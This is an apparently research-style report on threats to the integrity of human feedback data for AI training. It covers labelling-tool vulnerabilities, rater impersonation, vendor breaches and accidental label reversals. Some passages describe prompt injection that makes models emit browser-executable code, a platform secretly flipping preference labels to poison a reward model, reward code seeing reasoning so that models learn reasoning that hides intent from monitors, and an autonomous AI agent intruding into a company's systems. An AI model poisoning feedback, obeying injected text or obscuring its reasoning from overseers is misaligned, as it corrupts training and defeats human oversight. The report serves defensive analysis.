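### Staff who could promote themselves in CVAT

CVAT is an open-source tool for labelling images and video. According to MITRE's *CVAT vulnerable to privilege escalation of users with staff status* (2026), anyone with a staff account could change their own permissions, make themselves a superuser and gain full access to the data. The flaw affected versions 1.0.0 to 2.54.0, and version 2.55.0 fixes it. Teams that can't upgrade can remove staff status from anyone they wouldn't trust as a superuser.

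Fewer people could exploit this flaw than the Label Studio one, because most raters would not have staff status. Those who could were insiders, such as a project coordinator at a vendor who needs some administrative powers but shouldn't be able to alter finished labels. With superuser rights, that person could change any label in the system without stealing anyone's password, and the resulting records might look like routine administration. CISA rated the technical impact as total, compared with partial for the Label Studio flaw, and listed no exploitation as of 23 January 2026.

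An earlier CVAT flaw could expose users' data but did not alter their labels. NVD's *CVE-2025-49135 Detail* describes how a user who knew the file name of another person's uploaded backup could make a project from it and take the data. Uploads of annotations were not affected, and CVAT fixed the flaw in version 2.40.0.

CVAT's users mostly draw boxes around objects rather than compare chatbot answers, so neither flaw is direct evidence about preference data. But the access problem also applies to any labelling tool with several levels of staff.

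### The Gradio audit

Both of those tools have built-in accounts and projects. Many research teams instead build a small rating page, often with Gradio. This open-source library from the AI company Hugging Face turns a few lines of code into a web page for a model. One such page is the original Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compared answers from two models and voted for the better one.

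Hugging Face hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine Gradio before the release of version 5. The firm's report, *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024), lists 27 findings from four weeks of effort: 8 high severity, 1 medium, 11 low, 6 informational and 1 undetermined. The review covered the Gradio server and its sharing feature, which gives a page on a developer's computer a public link by routing traffic through a relay.

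Six of the high-severity findings concerned the server. Trail of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* describes how attackers could have taken over accounts in some configurations, read files on the host machine, or diverted users' traffic and stolen their chatbot conversations. The other two findings concerned sharing and matter more for feedback. The link to the relay lacked strong encryption, so someone able to intercept the traffic could read and modify it. On a shared rating page, that traffic would include the responses sent to the rater and the rater's choice sent back. The reviewers also gained full control of the server that specifies which relay each shared page uses. An attacker with that control could have sent everyone's traffic through a malicious relay.

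One low-severity finding could matter a lot for labels. Gradio did not check that a value submitted through a dropdown menu was one of the menu's options. This is a nuisance in a model demonstration, but on a page that collects ratings from 1 to 5, a visitor might be able to submit 500 unless the page's author had added a separate check. If 99 people gave a 3 and one person submitted 500, the average would rise from 3 to almost 8. General severity scores measure harm to a computer system, so a team that collects feedback has to re-rank the findings by harm to its data.

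In response to the results, Hugging Face's Gradio team encrypted the relay connection, deleted old code from the sharing server, and added automated security tests. Trail of Bits then reviewed the fixes and concluded that the team had sufficiently addressed every reported issue. Gradio 5 came out on 9 October 2024.

The published list of questions behind the audit, which Trail of Bits says is incomplete, covers stolen files, planted files, access to internal networks, injected code and ways around the login. It includes no question about whether the server stores the user's choice correctly, so a tool could pass such an audit and still log the wrong response.

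In July 2024, GitHub Security Lab (2024) reported eight other flaws in Gradio, all in the automated workflows that test and publish its code. An outsider could have used them to steal secret tokens and gain write access to the code repository. An attacker with that access could have altered the library, compromising every rating page that installed the altered version. The flaws therefore concern compromised dependencies as well as interfaces. Trail of Bits had also examined some of these workflows, but its three findings there were only low-severity or informational.

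More flaws have emerged since. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-63* (2026) describes one that could give any visitor the server owner's Hugging Face access token if the page had a login button and was hosted outside Hugging Face. The flaw dates back to version 4.16.0 and was fixed in version 6.6.0. It was very probably in the code that Trail of Bits reviewed, yet none of the 27 findings appears to describe it. A thief could do whatever the token's permissions allowed, which might include editing the dataset where the page stored its votes.

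OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2178* (2026) describes a flaw that is more relevant to attribution. Before version 6.15.0, one part of Gradio used a single shared web client for everyone on the same deployment. An attacker who controlled any page on Hugging Face's hosting service could plant a cookie in that client, which would then send it with other users' requests. A rating page that relied on such a cookie to tell its raters apart could credit several people's judgements to a session that the attacker had chosen. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59806* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another flaw, from July, which version 6.20.0 fixed.

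Pages built on a library also inherit its flaws. FastChat, the software behind the original Chatbot Arena, uses the Gradio library. In October 2024, GitLab's *CVE-2024-47167* (2024) described a Gradio flaw that let outsiders make the server send requests into its own internal network. Five months later, GitLab's *CVE-2024-11603* (2025) listed the same kind of flaw at the same address in FastChat. In April 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-6608* (2026) reported that FastChat's side-by-side voting pages could let text past the content filter, because the developers had corrected one file and missed three others with the same mistake. Chatbot Arena's successor, LMArena, moved to a rebuilt site in 2025, so these reports mainly concern the older code and anyone else who still runs it.

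### Model output as untrusted content

A model writes most of the text on a rating page, which creates an unusual security risk. If a prompt asks for a web page, a good response consists of code that a browser can run. An attacker may also be able to plant hostile code in a response through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model reads. If the rating page inserts the response without precautions, the rater's browser may run the code with the rater's login, and the code could submit votes as that rater.

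There is no published case of this on a page for paid raters, but other products have had the same flaw. The closest parallel is in Discourse, a discussion platform that can use a language model to flag posts for human moderators. OSV's *CVE-2026-27740* (2026) explains that Discourse trusted the model's raw output and displayed it in the moderators' review queue. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model produce harmful code, which ran when a moderator or administrator opened the flagged post. A rater viewing model output would be in almost the same position as the moderator. MITRE's *CVE-2026-27740* lists three patched versions, and CISA recorded no exploitation.

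In a similar case from customer service, Cybernews researchers got a Yellow.ai chatbot to generate code that could run in the browser of a human support agent who later joined the conversation. SC Media reports that this could have exposed the agent's session cookies and led to a breach of the support system. Yellow.ai responded that its production environment has different security settings, according to CX Today's *Yellow.ai’s Own Chatbot Got Tricked Into Generating Malicious Code, Reports*. It is therefore unclear whether an attacker could have reached real agents.

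OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, guidance from a nonprofit that sets widely used web security standards, recommends the usual defence, which is to treat the model "as any other user" and encode its output before display. Encoding converts special characters so that the browser shows code as text instead of running it. Developers find it harder to do this everywhere. AnythingLLM, an application for chatting with documents, cleaned model output everywhere it appeared except in chart captions. OSV's *CVE-2026-41318* (2026) describes how this omission could let code run in other users' browsers until version 1.12.1 fixed it.

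The choice of defence on a rating page also affects the feedback. Many websites sanitise untrusted text by deleting anything that looks dangerous. If a rating page did that to a response containing web code, the rater would judge a shortened version while the preference pair stored the original. The rater might then mark the response down for missing code that the model had written. Encoding the text avoids this mismatch because it shows every character. When raters need to see the code running, for instance to compare two web page designs, the interface can run each design in an isolated frame that has no access to the rater's login.

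### What open tools show about private ones

Most feedback that trains leading models probably passes through private software at laboratories and vendors, and outsiders can't check that software's code for flaws. The advisories about open tools are useful but limited evidence about this private software.

Public advisories don't show how many flaws private tools have. Developers of open software publish them largely because other people run copies of the software and need to know when to upgrade. A vendor that finds a flaw in its own website can fix it quickly without telling anyone. The lack of public advisories about Scale AI's rating pages is therefore not evidence that they are safer than Label Studio, and Gradio's long list of advisories partly reflects how many people have examined it.

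The kinds of flaw are more likely to carry over to private tools, which also have accounts, permission levels and pages that display text from strangers and models, so their developers can make the same mistakes. *XSS Marks the Spot*, by the security company Imperva, describes such mistakes in OpenAI's ChatGPT. It reports a cross-site scripting flaw in the web interface and a permissions flaw that let any user download files attached to other people's public custom chatbots. ChatGPT has a great many users and presumably gets more security attention than an internal rating page does.

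Private rating pages face fewer attackers than public ones when only a laboratory's own staff can log in. The argument is much weaker for a vendor's platform as large as Mercor's, where many people have accounts, because an attacker needed only an ordinary account to exploit the Label Studio flaw.

A tool is not necessarily safe because its source code is available. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) demonstrates an attack in which an RLHF platform corrupts the training it is supposed to carry out. The paper argues that users struggle to assess the safety of both closed tools and open-source frameworks because the machine learning inside them is so complex, and it calls for security analysis tools made for RLHF platforms.

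A laboratory could run some useful tests of its vendor's annotation interface without the source code. It could open test accounts, enter a known list of choices through the ordinary rating page, and compare them with the records the vendor delivers. It could also include responses containing harmless web code to see whether the page displays them exactly, and check whether one rater's account can change another's answers. These tests would catch responses in the wrong order, text stripped from a response, or a missing permission check at the time of testing. They would not reveal someone who selectively altered records later, and detecting that takes signed records and tamper-evident logs.

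## Raters' devices, input hardware and workplaces

Even a flawless rating page can record only what the rater's computer sends it, and many paid raters use their own laptops on home networks.

Equipment can distort feedback even without an attacker. A worn mouse button sometimes registers one press as two, and on a fast rating page the second press might answer the next question before the rater has read it. That is a failure of integrity, because the rater never decided on the recorded answer. A bad headset causes a different problem, because people who grade speech judge honestly but hear something worse than what the model produced.

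### What the server can see

When a rater presses a mouse button, the mouse sends a message to the computer. The operating system passes this to the browser as a click at a point on the screen, and the page's code identifies the answer at that point. The browser then sends the server a request containing the answer and a session token, a secret string that the server issued at login. If the token is valid, the server records the answer as that rater's.

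The server receives only the final request from the rater's computer. A valid token shows that someone logged in to the account earlier, and encryption protects the request as it crosses the network, but neither shows what happened on the computer before the request was sent. The same request can come from a rater's click, a program that generates clicks, or a stranger operating the computer from another country.

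The page can collect further clues, such as pointer movements and the time the rater took. These may expose crude automation, but the code that collects them runs on the computer under suspicion, so anyone who controls that computer can alter them. The clues also do little to detect a human impostor, who reads the responses and moves the mouse much as the real rater would.

An ordinary computer will usually accept keystrokes from any newly connected device that identifies itself as a keyboard. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns employers about external hardware that exploits this. The hardware carries a laptop's screen, keyboard and mouse signals over the internet, so that someone elsewhere can operate the laptop. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that such hardware works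 even before the computer has started up, and that corporate security teams find it hard to spot.

### Working at home and in a supervised room

In a supervised annotation room, the vendor owns the computers and the network and can keep out phones and personal laptops, and a supervisor can see who is using each computer. At home, a rater may share the computer with relatives or leave it logged in, and the vendor has little idea what else is running on it. But home working lets a vendor hire a physicist in any city, which matters more as laboratories look for specialists.

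Having raters work in a shared room provides good evidence of who was present and makes it harder to copy prompts, but it does little to show whether a rater read the responses. Because the raters also share a network and administrators, one dishonest administrator could affect all of them at once.

Microsoft moved from home working towards controlled rooms after press reports about its contractors. Sophos' *Microsoft now reviewing Skype audio in ‘secure’ places (not China)* recounts a *Guardian* interview, published in January 2020, with a man who had spent two years in Beijing reviewing recordings from Microsoft's calling service, Skype, and its voice assistant, Cortana. He was eventually allowed to work from home, using a web application on his personal laptop. He said new contractors received their login details in an unencrypted email, and everyone who joined in the same year had the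 same password. He could not remember any proper identity check.

The Next Web's *Skype audio recordings were reviewed in China with ‘no security’* (2020) describes the work as grading the translation software in Skype and Cortana, so it is an early example of human feedback on AI. Both articles focus mainly on the risk of unauthorised access to the recordings, and Sophos also raises the possibility of interception by the Chinese government. The shared password also weakened authenticity, because anyone who knew it and a colleague's username could probably have submitted work as that colleague. The account comes from one anonymous contractor, and neither article reports that anyone intercepted a recording or altered a grade.

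Microsoft said that, after earlier reports in the summer of 2019, it had already ended human grading for Skype and for Cortana on Xbox consoles and moved the rest to "secure facilities" in a small number of countries, none of them China. The statement, as quoted by Sophos, does not describe the controls inside those facilities. Microsoft also said that reviewers heard de-identified clips, typically shorter than ten seconds. Short clips limit what a compromised computer can leak, but they also remove context that a grader might need.

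### Computers operated by someone else

North Korea's remote-work fraud is the best evidence that employers can lose track of who is using a computer. The North Korean government has skilled workers apply for jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and takes most of their pay. Because a company may ship a new employee a laptop, the workers pay someone in the country where they claim to live to receive it and keep it online. A home that hosts several of these laptops is called a laptop farm.

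The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, from May 2026, describes two such hosts. Matthew Knoot, in Nashville, received laptops addressed to "Andrew M.", a real American whose identity the conspirators had stolen. He installed remote desktop software, which a North Korean worker used to operate the laptops from China. The employers paid more than $250,000 for work done through Knoot's laptop farm and spent over $500,000 auditing and repairing their systems.

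The other host, Erick Prince, also ran a company that supplied "certified" workers, although he knew they were abroad and using false identities. His case is closer to how laboratories buy feedback, because the employers relied on a middleman to vouch for people they had never met. The two schemes affected nearly 70 US companies, and each man was sentenced to 18 months in prison. In an earlier and larger case, the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports a 102-month sentence for Christina Chapman, who helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 companies.

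Mascellino describes how the security firm Nisos observed one operation from the inside after a fake "AI architect" applied for a job at the firm in June 2025. Nisos sent the applicant a specially prepared laptop, and its camera showed a closet stacked with machines. The firm counted roughly 40 devices on the network, about half of them in active use.

The FBI says that these workers also pay Americans to appear on camera, verify identities and submit fingerprints. The hired American could therefore pass a vendor's periodic face checks while someone else did the work. Most of the workers have orders to record their screens as proof of their activity, so they almost always take data with them. On a rating project, those recordings would include confidential prompts and any gold questions shown.

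None of these official accounts mentions data labelling. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning with other governments, lists web pages, mobile applications, software and blockchain applications among the work the North Koreans seek. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) names two other occupations to which the fraud is spreading, neither of which is labelling.

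The account market that AlgorithmWatch investigated provides the closest link. One advertisement there showed an Outlier dashboard and offered "different profiles" and "proxies", which can make a connection appear to come from another place. The advertisement suggests that some sellers of rating accounts expect location checks, but it doesn't connect them to laptop farms or to North Korea. There is no publicly known case of anyone using a rater's computer, remotely or through a false keyboard, to corrupt the feedback that trains a model.

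### Recorded keystrokes as training data

A model that operates a computer can learn from recordings of people using a mouse and keyboard. These people supply demonstrations instead of choosing between two responses. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in April that Meta was installing software on its US employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes an internal announcement saying that models still struggled with basic actions such as choosing from dropdown menus.

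Meta at first gave employees no way to opt out of its recording software. They worried it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. In May, more than 1,600 of them signed a petition warning of breaches, and by June the company was letting people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes.

The security risk raised in the petition proved real. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* cites an internal notice that employee data in 45,000 database tables had been open to anyone at the company. The tables included private conversations, performance data and full prompts. Meta's chief technology officer told staff that the programme had not met the standards in its privacy review. According to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026), a permissions problem caused the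 exposure, and no outside attacker was involved. Meta suspended the programme on 22 June and said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data.

The reports describe people reading the data and do not establish whether anyone could have changed it. But leaked keystrokes can cause worse problems than leaked preference pairs. If a recording includes an engineer's password, a colleague who reads it might be able to log in as that engineer and alter other data.

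A recording system has the same authenticity problem as a rating page. If an employee lets an AI agent fill in a form, the software may store the agent's clicks as an example of how people work. In mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any models on the data. Business Standard reports that participation would be optional if the programme resumed.

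### Robot demonstrations and brain signals

People can also teach robots by demonstration. An operator moves a controller, the robot copies the movement, and the system stores each movement with the robot's camera images. Training then adjusts a model to predict the movement from the images.

Small timing errors can make these records inaccurate. If the operator's hand moves at half a metre per second and the movement log runs a tenth of a second behind the cameras, each stored position is five centimetres off, which is enough to miss the handle of a cup. The operator really made every movement in the log, so a check that ignored the images would find nothing wrong.

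Researchers have also experimented with brain signals as feedback. Electrodes on a person's scalp can pick up a characteristic response when the person notices a mistake. Software called a decoder turns this response into an error signal, which the machine can learn from without the person pressing anything.

Decoder errors matter most when disapproval is rare. Suppose a person disapproves of 20 out of 100 robot actions, and the decoder classifies 80% of both good and bad actions correctly. It flags 16 of the 20 bad actions but also 16 of the 80 good ones, so half of its flags are false. An investigator would have trouble telling tampering from decoder error, because the person never entered an answer to compare with the record. Keeping the raw signal and the exact version of the decoder would help.

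Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an attacker could alter training feedback on its way from a robot controller, a brain sensor or a keystroke recorder. No attacks on these channels are known either, though theorists have discussed machines that take over their own input devices.

### What the defences establish

A hardware security key is a small device that holds a cryptographic secret. At login, the server sends the key a random challenge, and the key signs it, usually after someone touches the device. The server can check the signature without learning the secret. If Microsoft's contractors had used such keys, a colleague's username and the shared password would not have been enough to log in.

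| Defence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | Someone with the key was there at login | Who touched it, and who clicked afterwards |
| Managed computer | The work came from a known machine with approved settings | Who was operating the machine |
| Limits on connected devices | The computer rejects types of hardware that the employer has not approved | Whether a device has identified itself truthfully |
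| Supervised room | A known person was at a known computer | Whether that person paid attention, and whether the administrators are honest |

The laptop-farm cases show that owning a computer is not enough to secure it. Employers supplied the laptops that Knoot hosted, but he could still install remote desktop software on them. Stricter settings might have stopped him, but software restrictions alone do not control what someone plugs into a laptop.

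The FBI therefore recommends combining several weak signs of fraud. The joint alert lists some that an online work platform could look for, including several accounts using one internet address, one identity document appearing on several accounts, and unusually long login sessions. Many of these signs have innocent explanations. For example, two raters who share a flat may also share an internet address. The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate workers.

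When few raters are impostors, a check can flag more honest people than impostors. Suppose 50 of a vendor's 10,000 raters have someone else operating their computers, and a check catches 90% of those cases while wrongly flagging 2% of honest raters. It flags 45 impostors and 199 honest people, so more than four in five flags are wrong. If the vendor acts only when a second, independent check of the same quality also flags the rater, it catches about 40 impostors and wrongly accuses about four people. Real checks are rarely independent, though. Flatmates who share an internet address may also share a computer and trigger both checks, so a person should review the case before the vendor withholds anyone's pay.

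None of these measures would reliably catch malicious software that changes a rater's answer before the browser sends it. A vendor could look for such changes by having raters repeat some comparisons on a separate, trusted computer. Raters should choose again without seeing the stored answer, since most people in Wu's experiment accepted a choice they had never made. If honest raters repeat their own choices 85% of the time and the software reverses 20% of answers, agreement falls to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 71%. A hundred repeats would probably reveal that drop. If the software reverses only 1%, agreement falls by 0.7 percentage points, so the vendor would have to concentrate the repeats on the subjects an attacker is most likely to target.

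## Vendors, logs and stored feedback records

Once a rater's answer reaches the server, the rater has no control over it and usually can't look it up again. Several companies and a lot of software may handle the record in the weeks before it reaches a model, and a fault at any of them can leak or change it.

The publicly known security incidents in this part of the channel are mostly leaks. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders gained access to files at Scale AI, Mercor and Fireworks AI, three companies that handle training data. None of the published accounts mentions an altered human judgement. The known cases in which wrong feedback from this part of the channel reached a model were accidents, and in two of them people found the fault only after a model had trained on the feedback.

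### Reading a record and changing it

Between the vendor's server and the laboratory's filters, a record may also pass through an outside logging service that keeps a second copy, online storage that both companies can access, and a script that converts the delivered file into preference pairs.

At every step, somebody has a credential, such as a password or an API key, that gives access to the latest copy of the records. Read permission lets the holder copy them, but replacing them requires write permission. A thief with a read-only key could learn every prompt and answer but couldn't change a label. A company that announces "unauthorised access" to a dataset could mean read or write access.

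A laboratory can detect an intruder's edits to a vendor's database by comparing it with the batch the vendor delivered, but only if the edits were made after delivery. If the intruder edits the database before delivery, the laboratory receives the false version and the two copies agree.

### Scale AI's open project files

Scale AI's trouble with spam became public in June 2025. The same month, *Business Insider* reported that the company was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI through Google Docs files that anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarises what the reporters found in 85 documents totalling thousands of pages. The files included at least seven confidential manuals about problems with Google's chatbot Bard, labelled audio clips for training Meta's chatbots to speak, and 700 prompts from an xAI project on conversation.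 Spreadsheets listed contractors' private email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating".

Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files, apparently including some of the contractor lists. This is the only one of the three companies' cases in which published accounts show that outsiders could change material used to manage feedback.

The possible damage depends on which file was edited. If someone had edited an instruction manual, raters would have followed false instructions, and every record would still have matched what a rater entered. An edited contractor list could have led Scale to keep work from contractors who cheated or discard work from honest ones. Neither edit would have changed a stored judgement, so a laboratory that checked only its preference pairs would have missed both.

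Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta did not respond. Nobody has reported an altered file or judgement. It is not public who opened the documents or whether Scale checked them for edits. Google Docs normally keeps earlier versions, so Scale could probably have checked.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor's breach began with LiteLLM, a third-party open-source library that connects applications to AI services. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), an attacker uploaded two malicious releases of the library to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, on 24 March 2026. The releases were available for about 40 minutes and were designed to collect passwords, cloud keys and other credentials from the computers that installed them.

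Nolan (2026) reported on 2 April, in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, that the company had confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Mercor said it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside experts were investigating. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The samples it published appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer specific questions about these claims, and it was unclear how the gang had obtained the data.

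The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) draws on court filings and the hackers' claims to list what was stolen, including a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. A class action filed on 1 April alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. If the claims are accurate, the theft could also weaken authenticity at other vendors, because a rater's identity papers and interview video are much of what an impostor needs at sign-up.

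The laboratories worried instead that competitors might learn how they select data, instruct raters and train models. The Next Web, citing WIRED, reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported the same two days later. OpenAI said it was investigating but had not paused its projects. Anthropic made no public comment, though The Next Web also mentions an investigation there.

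Whether the intruders could change records as well as read them depends on which credentials they stole and what those credentials allowed, and neither is public. A database password taken from a running application often permits both reading and writing, because the application has to save new work. Nobody has reported altered feedback from the breach, but the published facts don't rule out write access.

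During LiteLLM's clean-up, its developers looked for tampering by comparing the published files of every release from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code, and found them all clean. This worked because the attacker had not touched the source code, so the developers could use it as an independent reference. To check feedback in the same way, a vendor would need a separate copy of the original clicks that an intruder in the main database could not reach.

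### The Fireworks AI intrusions

Fireworks AI runs and trains openly available models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the company's successive statements. Fireworks first said that the intruder had reached API keys and other secrets that customers stored for evaluation jobs, and that the company had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. On 9 November it widened the scope, saying that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

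By then, in a second intrusion, attackers had broken into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). On 24 October they used that access to reach the company's development machines and run their own program, which affected more customer data. Claims Journal cites an unnamed source who put the number of files in the tens of thousands.

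Running a program on a company's machine can be worse than copying a file, because the program can change whatever that machine has permission to change. Published accounts do not establish whether these machines could write to customers' datasets. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the November notice, Fireworks replaced the affected credentials, tightened access to storage, strengthened its audit logs, and temporarily stopped customers from uploading or downloading training datasets themselves. These steps make it harder to tamper with datasets in the future, but they do not show whether anyone had already done so.

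The coding company Cursor, a Fireworks customer, provided the clearest account of the training data involved. It had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing coding-agent traces, which are records of an AI agent's work during users' programming sessions. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, says that the attacker obtained this key and copied traces from fewer than 0.05% of users. The traces were mostly from 2025, and Cursor was permitted to use them for training. They are closer to demonstrations than to preference pairs, but a session can include a user's corrections, which a laboratory may treat as feedback.

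The key was read-only, so the attacker could not have used it to change the traces. But a few traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used those to enter some of Cursor's internal tools and found another credential there that allowed changes. On 29 October the attacker placed malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that supplies Cursor's extension marketplace. Up to 5,000 users may have received a malicious copy in the roughly 11 hours before Cursor removed them.

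Cursor reports no altered traces. It says the attacker never reached its production systems or the code it ships to users. It also says it has since deactivated the key, replaced every exposed credential it found and restricted where its suppliers' credentials work. But the case supports the concern about passwords in Meta's keystroke recordings, because a read-only leak gave the attacker the means to change something else.

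### Faults without an attacker

Accidents provide better evidence than attacks of how wrong feedback travels, because the people responsible have less reason than an intruder to hide what happened. A sign reversal like OpenAI's in 2019 would turn the gap of 1.39 in the 80-to-20 example into −1.39. An attacker could get the same result by flipping all 100 votes. OpenAI's raters couldn't correct the fault by voting carefully, because the more consistently they marked down the model's explicit text, the more strongly training favoured it. The researchers noticed only after training had finished.

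UltraFeedback is a public dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored and criticised four responses to each prompt. Some scores of 1, the worst possible, became 10, the best. This error was harder to see because it affected only part of the data. Although the scores came from a model, the records pass through the same kind of conversion as human ratings.

A single error of this kind can spoil every comparison built from a prompt. Suppose four responses should have scores of 8, 7, 6 and 1, but the 1 becomes a 10. A script that picks the highest-scoring response as the preferred one will then pick the worst of the four, whichever response it uses for comparison. The file would look normal, because 10 is a valid score and every prompt still has a highest-scoring response.

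Staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, noticed the problem in 2023 when they sorted the dataset by score and read the top responses. Some were poor, and the written criticism stored with them was harsh. By then Hugging Face had already used the dataset to train Zephyr, a small chatbot that did well on public tests. A model can evidently perform well despite many reversed records, so a good test result is weak evidence of clean data. Argilla's staff could recognise the error only because the dataset stored the reasons with the scores, instead of just bare preference pairs.

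In 2026 laboratories disclosed a different kind of training error, which exposed models' written reasoning to some of the software that scores their answers during training. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide it from this software, called reward code. If the reward code has access to the reasoning, training may teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, and that reasoning is then less useful to people who monitor the model for bad intentions.

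The stored judgements don't change in such a case, so comparing them with clicks wouldn't reveal a problem. The scores can look normal too. To notice the fault, engineers have to check the reward code's inputs as well as its outputs, for example by logging the inputs and searching them for text that shouldn't be there.

### A dishonest training platform

A dishonest company could choose which records to change, whereas an accident affects whatever passes through the faulty code. The 2025 paper *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* tests this possibility. In its scenario, a user sends preference pairs to a platform that trains both the reward model and the language model. An attacker has either built the platform or altered an open-source one. The user wants a model that produces less hate speech, and the platform secretly works against that aim.

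The platform used a classifier, a small model trained to recognise a subject, to find the pairs that involved hate speech. It then flipped the labels on some or all of those pairs and left all other labels unchanged. Customers working on other subjects would get normal results, so the platform's good reputation among them would be weak evidence that it could be trusted.

The researchers used 6,192 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, and the classifier marked a quarter of them as relevant. They trained two kinds of reward model, DistilBERT and the smallest GPT-2, and used a separate test set to measure how often each one gave a higher score to the response that people had chosen.

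| Relevant pairs flipped | Share of the whole dataset | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 13% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Overall accuracy would be a poor way to detect the tampering. Flipping every relevant pair lowered GPT-2's accuracy by only about three percentage points, which a user could easily blame on difficult data, and the model did slightly better with half of those pairs flipped than with a quarter. The damage was clearer on a separate set of examples related to hate speech, the targeted subject, which the corrupted reward models generally scored higher than the clean ones did.

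The researchers then used the reward models to train three sizes of GPT-2, with 117 to 762 million parameters, and scored the resulting text with a clean reward model. Flipping even a quarter of the relevant pairs shifted the scores noticeably, usually downwards. The largest model did not follow the others' pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that the exact effect is hard to predict.

These are small, old models, and the researchers did not search extensively for the best training settings or ask people to judge the text. The clean reward models they used as a measure agreed with people only about two-thirds of the time. Hate speech made up a quarter of the data, so the results might differ for a rarer subject. The experiment shows that a platform could interfere selectively with small models, but it provides no evidence that any real platform has done so.

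A user who checked the uploaded file afterwards might find it intact, because the platform could flip labels only in the copy it trained on. The user could test for this better by training a second reward model elsewhere on the same data and comparing the two on sensitive subjects. That costs more, and the platform would have to hand over its reward model. With DPO, the user would have to compare two finished language models instead.

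### From "no tampering reported" to "no tampering occurred"

To conclude from the lack of reports that nobody altered any feedback in these breaches, we have to assume that tampering would leave a trace and that someone would look for it, recognise it and make it public.

If someone changes a label from A to B, the record itself shows no sign of the change, because both are valid entries. An investigator needs an older copy of the data or an activity log. Label Studio's free edition has no activity log, and conversion scripts that overwrite their input routinely destroy the older copy.

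Whether anyone checks feedback records for tampering depends partly on who would complain. Investigations tend to concentrate on what an intruder took, because people whose documents leak have to be told and customers want to know whether their secrets were exposed. A reversed preference has no obvious victim. Some companies do check for tampering. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion in which an autonomous AI agent system reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. This is more useful than a general assurance, but the datasets known to have been accessed were internal, not public.

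Early findings can also be wrong, which weakens the third premise. Notion, another Fireworks customer, concluded on 2 November that the intruders had reached only synthetic test data (*Fireworks AI incident*, 2026). Four days later Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November Notion found customers' chat transcripts in the affected files. David recounts that Uber, which also traced a breach to Fireworks, said its alerts never fired when the intruder used the vendor's valid credentials. These companies were looking for stolen data, which is easier to recognise than a small number of plausible but false votes.

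The last premise is probably the weakest for vendors. A vendor that found altered labels might tell the affected laboratory privately, and both would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Laboratories have sometimes published their own training errors, but an outsider can't tell how many they kept to themselves.

Motive and access give better reasons than the lack of reports to doubt that tampering occurred. The group behind the first Fireworks intrusion was after money, and investigators linked it to the resale of stolen access to AI models. Lapsus$ makes its money from extortion. Neither had an obvious reason to flip labels, which would earn nothing and might attract attention. The key to Cursor's traces was read-only, which is direct evidence against tampering by that route. But outsiders could edit Scale's documents, and little except the lack of reports suggests that nobody did.

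The value of silence can be put in numbers. Let p be the probability of tampering before considering whether anyone has reported it, and d the probability that tampering, if it happened, would lead to a public report. If false reports are negligible, then

P(tampering given no report) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

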